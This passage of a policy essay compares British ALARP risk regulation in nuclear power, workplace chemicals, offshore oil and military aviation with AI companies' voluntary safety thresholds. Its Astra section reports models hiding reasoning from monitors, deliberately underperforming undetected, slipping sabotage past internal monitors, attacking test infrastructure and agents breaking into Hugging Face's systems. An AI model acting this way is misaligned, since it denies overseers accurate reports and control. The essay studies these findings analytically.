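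The Fingleton taskforce on nuclear regulation wanted larger changes. According to the summary of the UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), the government should define the national standard for tolerable risk instead of leaving it to individual regulators. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the taskforce considered fixing a level at which a risk would count as ALARP, but decided against it. With such a level, operators would have known exactly when they could stop reducing a risk.

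In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), published in March, the UK government announced that an independent panel would report by June on how the nuclear industry should apply the three regions, without changing the framework or the legal dose limits. It also promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation after a consultation by the summer, and to finish any changes before the end of the year. This would keep the phrase that the taskforce wanted to replace, although a lenient definition could have a similar effect to replacing it. The government also plans a Nuclear Commission to settle disputes between regulators. As 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* explains, the taskforce suggested that novel or contentious decisions should go to the commission quickly, so ONR might not always have the final say on a safeguard.

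Two changes followed that affect inspectors directly. In June, ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announced a single guide to safety cases to replace two older ones, aiming to make safety cases practical documents that operators use. On 27 July ONR opened a consultation on the SAPs, and its *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) said the final version was expected in December 2026. ONR was still waiting for the panel's findings at the time.

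ONR's consultation document (2026) proposes renaming the BSO the "regulatory focus level", because it marks where inspectors should direct their attention and is not a target for operators. It also proposes raising some of the values. For a person off the site, the level for normal operation would rise from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year, which is still about a twenty-sixth of the average person's dose. For some accidents, the off-site level would rise from 0.01 to 0.1 millisieverts. The government had called the 0.02 figure overly conservative. According to Nuclear Engineering International, ONR's predecessor tightened dose targets in 2006 because doses had fallen, although estimates of the danger had barely changed.

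ONR adds that once an operator meets the focus levels, "inspectors should not seek additional safety improvements". The legal duty would remain, so the proposal would widen the region where operators have a duty but nobody presses them to act on it.

The American proposal to abolish ALARA goes further. The NRC's chairman told Federal News Network that it is part of a set of reforms prompted by urgent demand for electricity, partly from AI data centres.

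### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

Britain sets its own numerical limits on risk. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, covers civil nuclear power plants on land. It requires each member state to set up a regulator with the power to license, inspect and enforce, and to keep it effectively separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy. States must also ensure that operators assess a plant's safety before construction and throughout its life.

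The convention requires states to keep radiation exposure as low as reasonably achievable and within limits that each state sets for itself. It sets no common limit on the risk of an accident or on the dose a person may receive. Governments were therefore able to agree on a duty to keep reducing exposure without agreeing on a number, which may interest diplomats who cannot agree on a risk threshold for AI.

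The Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS) has no international inspectors to enforce it and no penalties. Each state reports on its own plants, and the other members question the report at review meetings. The UK government's *10th CNS UK national report* covers nine operating reactors. The government used its previous report to reply to suggestions and challenges from earlier meetings, so the questions do at least get public answers.

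After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed a binding amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that would have strengthened the requirements for new and existing plants. Member states declined to amend the convention and in 2015 adopted the legally non-binding Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. It calls on states to review existing plants regularly and to make reasonably practicable or achievable improvements in good time.

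## Evidence on what happens below a limit

If companies let risk rise to a limit whenever the law allows, a duty to keep reducing risk below that limit ought to change what they do. Britain came close to testing this with workplace chemicals. From 1989 to 2005, employers had to obey two kinds of limit on harmful substances in the air, and only one came with a duty to reduce levels further.

### Two kinds of limit for chemicals

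The Health and Safety Commission set an occupational exposure standard (OES) for a chemical when scientists could identify, with reasonable certainty, a concentration that posed no significant risk to health. Dimethylaminoethanol, which irritates the eyes and airways, is a typical case. Rats that breathed it at 8 parts per million for 90 days showed no ill effects. Officials set the standard at 2 parts per million over a working day to allow for gaps in the evidence.

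Many substances that cause cancer or asthma had no known safe concentration, so the Commission gave them a maximum exposure limit (MEL) instead. The two types of limit therefore carried different duties. The table also includes the single limit that replaced both in 2005.

| | OES | MEL | Workplace exposure limit, since 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May exposure exceed it? | Yes, if the employer corrects this as soon as reasonably practicable | No | No |
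| Must the employer go lower? | No | Yes, so far as is reasonably practicable | Yes, as low as reasonably practicable, for causes of cancer, genetic damage or asthma; for other substances the employer must follow good practice |

In *Occupational exposure limits for chemicals*, the HSE official Michael Topping treated the risk at an OES as negligible. An employer who met one could stop there, because further precautions would probably cost grossly more than they were worth. If employers did only what each kind of limit required, measurements from British factories should have clustered just under the OESs and fallen further below the MELs.

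HSE's researchers found a more basic problem when they interviewed the managers responsible for safety at 1,000 firms that used chemicals, 600 of them every day. Most of the firms had ten employees or fewer. About two in three managers claimed to understand the term "occupational exposure limit". When asked how they would check whether they were meeting one, only 28 per cent of the daily users and 12 per cent of the others mentioned monitoring. Among the others, Topping calls awareness of the different duties attached to the two limits "vanishingly small". Dyer adds in *Rethinking the limits* that many employers who knew the difference treated both limits the same way.

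Most of these employers did not know what the limit was, so they could not have been working up to it. They could not have been responding to the duty that applies below it either. Most said they took steps to control exposure, and Topping concluded that failures came from ignorance, not unwillingness to protect workers. That reading is generous, because managers have reason to describe themselves well to a safety regulator's researchers, and the researchers had no information on whether the controls worked.

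According to Topping, the larger chemical companies had no difficulty with the regulations, and they would have been the companies to check for working up to a limit. The survey cannot show whether they did this, because it recorded what managers knew and did not measure exposure.

### Why Britain replaced both limits

The low level of understanding was the Health and Safety Commission's main reason for change, but the Commission also had doubts about the OES itself. Its 2003 *Proposals to introduce a new occupational exposure limits (OEL) framework* said that people saw OESs as safe because the law did not require employers to go below them. This is close to the moral claim that people take the legal limit for the decent standard. The Commission offered it as an observation, without a survey of attitudes to support it.

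The belief was also unsound, because scientists knew enough about very few chemicals to say that nobody exposed at the limit would come to harm. Some substances, such as bromochloromethane, fitted neither category. Officials suspected that it might cause cancer, because similar chemicals did, so they could not declare any level safe. But they had not established that it seriously endangered workers, which the rules required for an MEL.

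Under *Amendments of the Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations 2002*, the 2005 law that replaced the old system, an employer controls exposure adequately only if it follows eight principles of good practice and keeps exposure below any workplace exposure limit. The principles include designing work to minimise the release of a substance and checking regularly that the controls still work. For substances that can cause cancer, heritable genetic damage or asthma, adequate control also requires reducing exposure to as low as is reasonably practicable.

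The Commission described the new limit as a "backstop". Suppose a paint shop measures solvent in its air at half the limit. Under an OES, it did not have to reduce its workers' exposure any further. Under the new rules, it can still break the law by leaving drums of solvent open, because it has not minimised the release. But the explicit duty to reduce exposure as low as reasonably practicable covers only the most dangerous substances. For the rest, the first principle sets a weaker requirement, that controls be in proportion to the health risk.

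Shifting the emphasis from exposure limits to control measures also made enforcement easier. An employer could argue that a single air sample above a limit was a fluke, but an inspector can see whether an extractor fan works.

The Commission planned to carry only about 150 of more than 500 limits into the new system, because many were decades old and no longer reliable. Industrial hygienists, who measure and control such exposures and used the limits most, objected and wanted to keep them, even as one check among several. According to Brightmine's *New COSHH Regulations approved by HSC*, they argued that most of the old limits had given people clear and useful reference points, even where the science behind them was poor. Officials then cut the number of deletions from more than 300 to 100.

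HSE had meanwhile begun publishing sheets that told small firms which controls to use for a given task, such as mixing powders or weighing out liquids. Dyer reports that 60 per cent of buyers had used the guidance to improve their controls. They had paid for advice, so the figure is weak evidence about firms that never bought the guidance.

### Deaths and doses below the limits

Accident statistics allow a second test. HSE's limit for workers is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year. In 1999/2000 the fatal accident rate in agriculture, one of the most dangerous industries, was 1 in 12,984, about one-thirteenth of the limit. Over a 40-year career, that is a 0.3 per cent chance of death, compared with about 4 per cent at the limit.

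This looks like strong evidence against the behavioural claim, since farmers could have exposed their workers to 13 times the risk before reaching the limit. But HSE's explanation of why its limits "rarely bite" weakens this evidence. Hazards serious enough to reach the limit usually also cause societal concerns, which determine whether the risk is acceptable before the limit does. HSE also set the limit for the activities that are hardest to control, so most industries stay well below it.

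Most industries were therefore already far below the limit when HSE set it, and would have been even if Parliament had never passed a duty to reduce risk. The gap shows that a limit set at the level of the worst performers does not cause everyone else's risk to rise to that level, but it doesn't show that the duty reduced anyone's risk.

An industry average also combines the risk to a farm's bookkeeper with the risk to the worker who drives its tractor on steep ground, which may be much closer to the limit. Fatal accident rates omit workers who die years later from diseases caused by their work, such as asbestos-related cancers.

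Radiation is a better comparison, because workers wear instruments that record their doses in the same units as the legal limit. The standard model in radiation protection assumes that each millisievert adds 0.005 percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer. By this model, a year at Britain's legal limit for workers, 20 millisieverts, adds 20 × 0.005 = 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000, which is the same as HSE's limit for accidents. A year at the American limit of 50 millisieverts adds 1 in 400.

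American reactor workers receive radiation doses far below their limit. A 2025 paper from Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, found that 58 per cent of the people monitored at commercial reactors in 2022 had no measurable dose, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The paper calls the ALARA duty "overly effective" and argues for abolishing it below the existing limit.

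Critics of a duty rarely complain that people comply with it too much, so their account carries some weight. They attribute the low doses to the regulator's detailed guidance on plant layout, remote handling, ventilation and decontamination, which in their view turned an aspiration into a binding requirement. That is plausible, though reactor owners also save money when their staff spend less time in contaminated areas. The 58 per cent presumably includes many people whose jobs seldom took them near a source. The doses of the welders and inspectors who work closest to the reactor would be a stricter test, but an average doesn't show them.

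Britain tightened its nuclear dose targets in 2006, after doses had already fallen below the old ones. This also suggests that meeting the old targets had not come to be seen as sufficient, since doses would otherwise have settled at them.

### Offshore criteria and offshore leaks

The best support for the behavioural claim comes from Norway's offshore industry. For more than 20 years, companies there had checked their plans against risk acceptance criteria, which are upper limits on the calculated risk of an installation. Norwegian rules also contained the ALARP principle, but in 2005 the Norwegian risk researchers Terje Aven and Jan Erik Vinnem observed that the criteria played a more active part in decisions than in Britain. They argued that, as a result, engineers concentrated on meeting the criterion when they should have been looking for the best overall arrangement at a reasonable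 cost.

Suppose a company's criterion for losing a platform crew's refuge is 1 in 1,000 a year and its analysts calculate 1 in 1,500. The project moves on because the criterion is met, and nobody asks whether moving a gas pipe to the other side of the platform, which costs almost nothing at the design stage, would have cut the risk to 1 in 5,000. If the analysts had calculated 1 in 900, they might have looked for a design change like this, or for a less cautious assumption that would bring the figure within the criterion.

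Aven and Vinnem argued about how companies use risk analysis and did not compare accident rates with and without risk criteria. Their argument still matters for the British model because Norway had both an upper limit and a duty to reduce risk below it. When the limit is easy to check and the duty is not, managers may attend only to the limit. Aven and Vinnem favoured doing without such criteria and weighing safety measures directly.

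British inspectors also found that an accepted safety case did not guarantee good conduct. Between 2004 and 2007 HSE examined maintenance on about 100 offshore installations. Performance varied widely, even between platforms of the same company. Managers often excused run-down equipment as not critical to safety, and did not understand how it could make a major accident worse.

Oil and gas leaks are a useful measure because disasters like Piper Alpha begin with one. HSE counted 61 major or significant leaks in British waters in 2008/09 and 85 the following year. The industry then set a target of halving its leaks within three years and nearly met it. Leaks can therefore rise under a safety case regime, and the large, rapid fall that followed suggests that reducing them had been practicable for some years before the industry tried.

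No fire or explosion on the scale of Piper Alpha has happened in British waters since 1988, but this is limited evidence that the safety case regime works. Such disasters were rare before the regime too, so the gap could be partly luck, and companies have also replaced some old platforms with simpler ones that need fewer people.

### Paper compliance

A safety case can also fail completely even when everyone who signs it is satisfied with it. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably reached a hot pipe, a danger present in the design for decades.

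The Ministry of Defence had commissioned a safety case for the Nimrod a few years earlier. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote it, a ministry project team managed the work, and the contractor QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case had been the best chance to find the danger, and that careful work would have found it.

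The people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and the exercise became a matter of producing documents to confirm it. BAE Systems left more than 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and more than 30 per cent "unclassified", and did not make this clear to its customer when it handed over the work. QinetiQ did not object. On paper, the ministry had a list of hazards, an assessment of each and an independent adviser's approval.

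BAE Systems failed to work out the risk of fire. This differs from stopping at a limit, because nobody there decided that the risk was low enough to leave alone. A company can't apply an ALARP duty to hazards it hasn't found, and more demanding paperwork makes it easier to mistake completing the paperwork for being safe.

The arrangement also lacked the independent regulator of the nuclear and offshore regimes. The ministry owned the aircraft, needed it to fly and approved its safety case, whereas a nuclear operator has to convince a regulator that can refuse permission. Haddon-Cave recommended an independent authority for military aviation, and the government created one in 2010. An independent regulator would have made it harder to accept an unfinished list of hazards, but the leaks and poor maintenance offshore happened under one.

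Nuclear workers describe something similar on a smaller scale. An operative quoted in Liversedge's *A new path for nuclear?* says that every document passes through three tiers of internal checking and comes back if a reference code is in the wrong format. The article links this to a warning in control-room research that operators can become experts at passing audits while losing their sense of the physical plant.

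### The complaint that ALARP is a ratchet

The nuclear industry's main complaint is that ALARP makes operators keep reducing risks that are already below the limit. In its final report, published by the UK government, the Fingleton taskforce wrote that ALARP "sometimes functions as a ratchet", requiring ever lower risks even when the benefits are negligible. If that is right, the claim that operators creep up to a limit is wrong about nuclear sites.

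The taskforce described several ways in which this happens. The simplest involves treating the number at the bottom of the tolerable region as a target. Nuclear inspectors divide a 1 in a million annual risk of death by the standard model's assumed risk of 5 per cent per sievert (1,000 millisieverts). This gives 0.02 millisieverts a year as the level at which they stop pressing for improvements at the site boundary, which is less than a hundredth of what the average person receives from all sources. International guidance recommends planning for a public dose below 0.3 millisieverts a year from any one source, and Canadian and Japanese operators typically plan for between 0.1 and 0.3. British designers who treat 0.02 as a target are therefore aiming 5 to 15 times lower.

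The standard for good practice rises in a similar way. When a new reactor has a better safety feature than the last one, inspectors and operators come to regard it as good practice, and then as a requirement for the next design. The taskforce says demands grow over time "with no clear link to an increase in risk". HSE told its staff that ALARP does not require standards to rise continually, but they will keep rising if inspectors and engineers treat the latest example as the minimum.

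The taskforce thought the balance of costs between operator and regulator mattered as much. An operator that disputes a request has to pay specialists, wait for an answer and perhaps annoy the people who will decide its next application. Adding another safeguard is usually cheaper, and electricity customers or taxpayers pay for it.

Its examples come from the British review of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a proven design that Hitachi-GE wanted to build. Some inspectors objected to the position of the spent fuel pool, citing a 30-centimetre limit on lifts at Sizewell B, which has a quite different design. One alternative was a ramp that needed a structure 230 metres long. Regulators eventually approved the original design, after considerable delay and expense.

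In the same review, the company added filters to two ventilation systems, which the taskforce says reduced the dose by one ten-thousandth of the legal limit. If the taskforce means the limit for the public, 1 millisievert a year, the filters reduced the most exposed neighbour's dose by 0.0001 millisieverts a year. By the standard model, that lowers the neighbour's yearly risk of death by 1 in 200 million. The taskforce's point is that the company added the filters even though it could have refused under the Edwards test, since almost any price would have been grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

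Precautions against one danger can also add to another. Kelvin Williams, an occupational hygiene consultant at Hinkley Point C, the nuclear station under construction in Somerset, told Liversedge that the specification requires a very smooth concrete finish even in underground areas where it serves no purpose. Workers have to grind the concrete down, which exposes them to silica dust, noise and vibration. Williams said nobody on the site could find out who wrote the specification, because its author had left long ago. HSE's rules already require a dutyholder to weigh the risks a precaution creates against its benefit.

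*Fingleton Review Comment*, from the British think tank Policy Exchange, blames the bias towards safety itself. It says ALARP replaces ordinary cost-benefit analysis with ratios of 10 to 1 and 2 to 1, and links this to the estimated costs of Hinkley Point C (£46 billion) and Sizewell C, a planned station in Suffolk (at least £40 billion). But the law contains no such ratios. The UK government has also given another reason for Hinkley Point C's cost, which is that Britain built no reactors for 22 years after Sizewell B started up, lost much of its skilled workforce, and is now paying to retrain an industry.

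### The replies and the government's response

The taskforce argued that operators naturally try to meet the nuclear regulator's lower values, because the guidance calls them objectives and says they "reflect modern standards and expectations". It was answering defenders of the values, who say they only tell inspectors when to stop looking and bind nobody. The taskforce has the better argument, and ONR's own plan to rename the values supports it. The ratchet is therefore the reverse of the ceiling-as-floor objection, since a line meant to mark where scrutiny ends became one that everyone had to reach.

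There is little evidence on how often operators add worthless safeguards. The taskforce relied on consultations and a handful of case studies chosen to illustrate its argument, and it did not count instances. One of its examples shows that operators can refuse. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, pushed back against excessive earthquake protection for a new building and saved about £94 million and nine months. Hitachi-GE was subject to the same law, so the difference lay in how far each organisation was willing to argue.

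Staffing may explain part of it. Kevin Bampton, who runs the British Occupational Hygiene Society, told Liversedge that ONR's occupational health team is tiny and has no time for collaborative conversations with operators, so when its inspectors see something wrong "they stamp on it hard". The inspectors' union made a similar complaint to Parliament about funding cuts. If they are right, hiring more experienced inspectors might do more than changing the legal test, which would leave the problem in place.

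The taskforce proposed that ministers direct ONR to presume that any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level is ALARP unless there were "strong and compelling reasons to the contrary". The taskforce had decided against a fixed level at which the duty ends, but this presumption would come close to one. It would also give nuclear operators something like the OES, the chemical limit at which employers could stop reducing exposure. The taskforce thinks that society should decide what counts as broadly acceptable and that regulators have had to guess. One drawback, suggested by the Commission's experience with chemicals, is that people may come to regard the level as safe because nobody has to go below it.

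The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce promised in its interim report to recommend nothing that "diminishes safety", and the UK government made a similar promise when it responded to the taskforce in March 2026. Prime Minister Keir Starmer wrote that the government's reforms were "not deregulation". He offered everyone in the industry a simple test, that a decision should not go ahead if it "adds cost and delay with little meaningful benefit", whereas Edwards starts from the presumption that the precaution goes ahead.

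The government did not adopt the presumption at once. It asked its expert panel to clarify what regulators should expect when a risk is below the broadly acceptable level, and said it would take further action if the clarification did not achieve what the taskforce wanted. It also promised to give ONR a statutory objective to support growth, climate and national security goals. Until it has that objective, ONR cannot count the benefits of nuclear power when it judges a safeguard.

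ONR (2026) welcomed the government's acceptance of the recommendations, and its chief executive, Mike Finnerty, described ONR as an "enabling regulator". The barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, in *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?*, see a tension between ministers' strategic direction and regulators' independence. They expect the outcome to depend less on the new structures than on how regulators, ministers and perhaps the courts resolve that tension.

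## What current AI thresholds require below the limit

Most limits on advanced AI work like Britain's old occupational exposure standards for chemicals, in that a company that meets the limit does not have to reduce risk further. AI companies wrote most of these limits themselves, after promising governments in 2024 that they would.

### The promise in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 companies voluntarily agreed to publish safety frameworks in time for the next summit, in France. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

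Each company promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", to explain how it chose them, and to monitor how close its models came to them. It also promised to continue developing or deploying a model only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

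Companies treat risk above current AI thresholds much like risk in HSE's unacceptable region, but they promise to reduce it only as far as the threshold. Suppose a company decides that it will not tolerate more than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that its model helps somebody carry out a massacre. Its analysts estimate the chance at 1 in 11,000, and a cheap filter would cut it to 1 in 100,000. The company could leave the filter out and still keep its promise, but ALARP would almost certainly require the filter.

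The companies also agreed to follow current best practice whatever the level of risk, for example by testing their models with simulated attacks and protecting unreleased models from theft. This is the closest the Seoul commitments come to HSE's rule that good practice is the minimum in every region. But HSE decides what counts as good practice and can enforce it, whereas the Seoul commitments give no one that role. Some of the practices are also vague, such as "to work toward information sharing".

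At the end of the summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The Paris Declaration of November 2026 still contained no shared thresholds, so the ones in use are the companies' own. Twelve companies had published frameworks when Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Six others, including Mistral and Zhipu, had promised frameworks but not published them.

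### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

The Seoul text let companies define thresholds by estimates of risk, by what a model can do, or in other ways. They mostly chose capability thresholds, which are easier to test. A developer can give a model a hundred hacking problems and count how many it solves. The yearly chance that somebody uses the model to shut down a hospital is harder to measure, because it also depends on what criminals and hospitals do, and on luck.

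In HSE's terms, a dangerous capability is a hazard, not a risk, so a company whose model crosses a capability threshold has found that it needs precautions, not that the risk is intolerable. The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading AI developers, describes thresholds in its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) as the points at which capabilities "may require additional scrutiny and/or safeguards". Similarly, British law brings a chemical site under the major accident rules because of how much chlorine it stores, but the site does not have to close when it reaches that quantity.

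OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve AI. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help a novice, someone with only a basic technical background, make a known biological or chemical weapon. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making one without human intervention.

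At the High threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases the model and suitable security during development. At Critical, it must have safeguards during development too. OpenAI also promises to "halt further development" at Critical, but this is a conditional halt rather than a ban. It lasts only until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard that OpenAI writes itself.

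Staff choose the safeguards by listing the plausible ways a model could cause severe harm, picking a precaution for each and deciding how well it has to work. They report the results with an assessment of the remaining risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI's leaders accept or reject its advice. A board committee oversees their decisions.

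OpenAI's requirement depends on the word "sufficiently", but OpenAI does not say what chance of severe harm it would accept. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, describes the 2025 version as clearer than its predecessor but criticizes the sections on safeguards for generally giving no level of assurance, so that the document "isn't much of a commitment". ALARP is also vague, but a British operator has to explain to somebody else why it stopped reducing risk where it did.

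The framework requires very little below the High threshold. If a model's test scores stay under the relevant marks, the advisory group may recommend no further action. Earlier versions had "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI removed in 2025 because they played no part in its operations. The company says its other safety work deals with less severe harms. That work may be extensive, but the thresholds do not require it.

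### The release of GPT-6 Astra

In 2026 OpenAI had to apply its highest threshold for the first time. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Weeks earlier, a different set of OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the two events had made its work on monitoring and containment more urgent.

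OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. It had also gone from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of a hardened operating system. In a test of 20 recently disclosed flaws, it found and used two more that were previously unknown.

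Two days later OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. It had delayed parts of the model's development, paused some training for two weeks and held back larger training runs for longer. It restarted the biggest of these on 28 August under new security requirements. OpenAI initially gave the most advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. Crossing the threshold therefore delayed OpenAI's work and probably frustrated some customers, but it did not keep the model off the market.

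OpenAI published evidence that the safeguards had improved. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that used jailbreaks to get forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In simulations designed to elicit attacks on the surrounding infrastructure when the assigned task was too hard, Sol attempted an attack 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did.

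These figures are encouraging, but they don't measure the remaining risk. If an attacker made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5 per cent chance of getting past the refusals, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 3 in 5. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences behind the refusals, such as classifiers that detect abuse and staff who respond to it. An estimate of the risk would have to include how often all the defences fail together and how much damage would follow.

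Monitoring had become a weaker defence. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, OpenAI reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read, and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes get sabotage past the company's internal monitors. OpenAI stressed that it had mostly seen this when the model was told to do it, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

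A British regulator would have asked what else OpenAI could have done, such as waiting another three months while it worked on monitoring, or releasing the model with its strongest cyber functions withheld from everyone. To justify rejecting these options, OpenAI would have had to show that the cost of each was grossly disproportionate to the risk it would have removed. OpenAI may have considered such options, but its own test required only that the safeguards be sufficient, and no regulator had to agree that they were.

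OpenAI was also changing its rules at the time, whereas a nuclear operator can't write its site's licence conditions while the reactor is starting up. In 2025 OpenAI had said that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August, two weeks before it rated Astra Critical.

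### Safety cases without a regulator

OpenAI has since moved closer to nuclear practice. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reports that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before each move from research to employee use and then to public release. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the system that contains them. It had also held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

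These stages resemble the hold points at which a reactor operator has to stop until ONR is satisfied, but OpenAI both writes the case and judges it. Its advisory group may review the decisions and its board committee may oversee them, but both are part of the organisation that wants to proceed. The Ministry of Defence similarly approved the safety case for its own Nimrod aircraft. An internal review can still be honest and strict, and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence that OpenAI's review affects its decisions, but outsiders cannot know how close the next decision will be.

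### Measuring risk against a competitor

Several companies reserve the right to do less to reduce risk if a competitor does less. They measure marginal risk, which is the risk a new AI system adds to a chosen baseline. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) treats marginal risk as one reason to include a danger in a framework, since a model that is no more useful to a terrorist than existing tools adds little risk. This measure becomes a problem when the baseline includes other companies' models, because a competitor's release of a riskier model can then make a new model's marginal risk look smaller.

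OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it must conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Stelling and colleagues found looser versions of this provision at other developers. Meta's threshold applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 said that if a rival lacked equivalent safeguards, the risk attributable to Anthropic would be small and it might lower its own requirements, though it would also press the US government to act.

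Small additions to risk can accumulate. Suppose five companies release models one after another, and each adds 10 per cent to the existing risk and judges that increase negligible. Together they raise the total risk by 61 per cent (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). A fixed limit on the total would eventually stop this, as would a duty on each company to take every reasonable precaution, whatever its rivals were doing.

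The companies argue that unilateral caution may achieve nothing. If a dangerous capability is already freely available, a developer that withholds it loses customers without protecting anyone. The Frontier Model Forum has warned that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if others press ahead. HSE deals with this by holding every company to the same standard. A company can't impose a standard on its competitors, so the argument supports regulation as much as flexibility.

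### Pledges that companies can withdraw

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained the best-known promise to stop, a commitment to pause training more capable models if the company could not put the necessary safeguards in place. In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a third version of the policy, which removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues criticise other companies for weakening their promises without explanation, but note that Anthropic published extensive reasons for the change.

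Google DeepMind made quieter revisions. One of its thresholds for AI that does AI research had given twice the 2020 to 2024 rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration. The next version dropped the example and used only the phrase "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The company also allowed itself to weigh marginal risk relative to competitors when it decides whether to deploy. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, replaced "would" with "may" in many of its commitments. Some of these changes may reflect better understanding, but readers can't tell from the documents alone.

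A company that hasn't pledged to stop may still do so. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, and said that the decision had nothing to do with any security incident. Anthropic had already dropped its pledge. The delay counts against the claim that companies always go as far as they are allowed, though a company can end voluntary restraint whenever it likes.

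### How the frameworks score on risk tolerance

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI tried to measure how much the frameworks commit companies to. They drew up 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and scored each of the 12 frameworks on every criterion, from 0 per cent for no mention to 100 per cent for the highest possible standard. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. One researcher scored three of the groups and another scored the fourth, then two colleagues checked all 780 scores for consistency.

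Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33. The median was 18, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54, so most could have improved a great deal by adopting existing practices.

Scores for risk tolerance, the maximum risk that a company is willing to accept, were among the lowest. Meta scored 22 per cent, OpenAI 16 and xAI 13, and almost all the others scored below 10. Most companies describe the outcomes they want to avoid, some quite specifically. xAI, for example, names attacks that cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But none of the companies states the maximum probability of such an outcome that it would accept.

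Without a likelihood, this limit is incomplete. If HSE's criterion for accidents that kill 50 people had no frequency attached, a chemical works could not tell whether it complied. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of jailbreaks that may succeed, and none showed that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk within the level it was willing to tolerate.

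Four companies shared the highest score for promises to stop, 50 per cent. One of them, xAI, said it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks are "material and unjustifiable". Eight companies scored 25 per cent or less.

The study has limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. Companies were scored on what they wrote, not what they did, so a careless company with a fluent document can outscore a careful one with a terse document. The scoring also covered whether a process existed, but not how good it was. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic's scores are for its May 2025 policy, which has since been replaced. Still, the finding on risk tolerance needs little judgement, because it depends on whether a document states a probability.

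### Green, yellow and red in Shanghai

The published framework that looks most like HSE's triangle is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, issued in July 2025 by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. In each area of risk, it sets a red line at an intolerable threshold and a yellow line that gives early warning that a model is approaching it.

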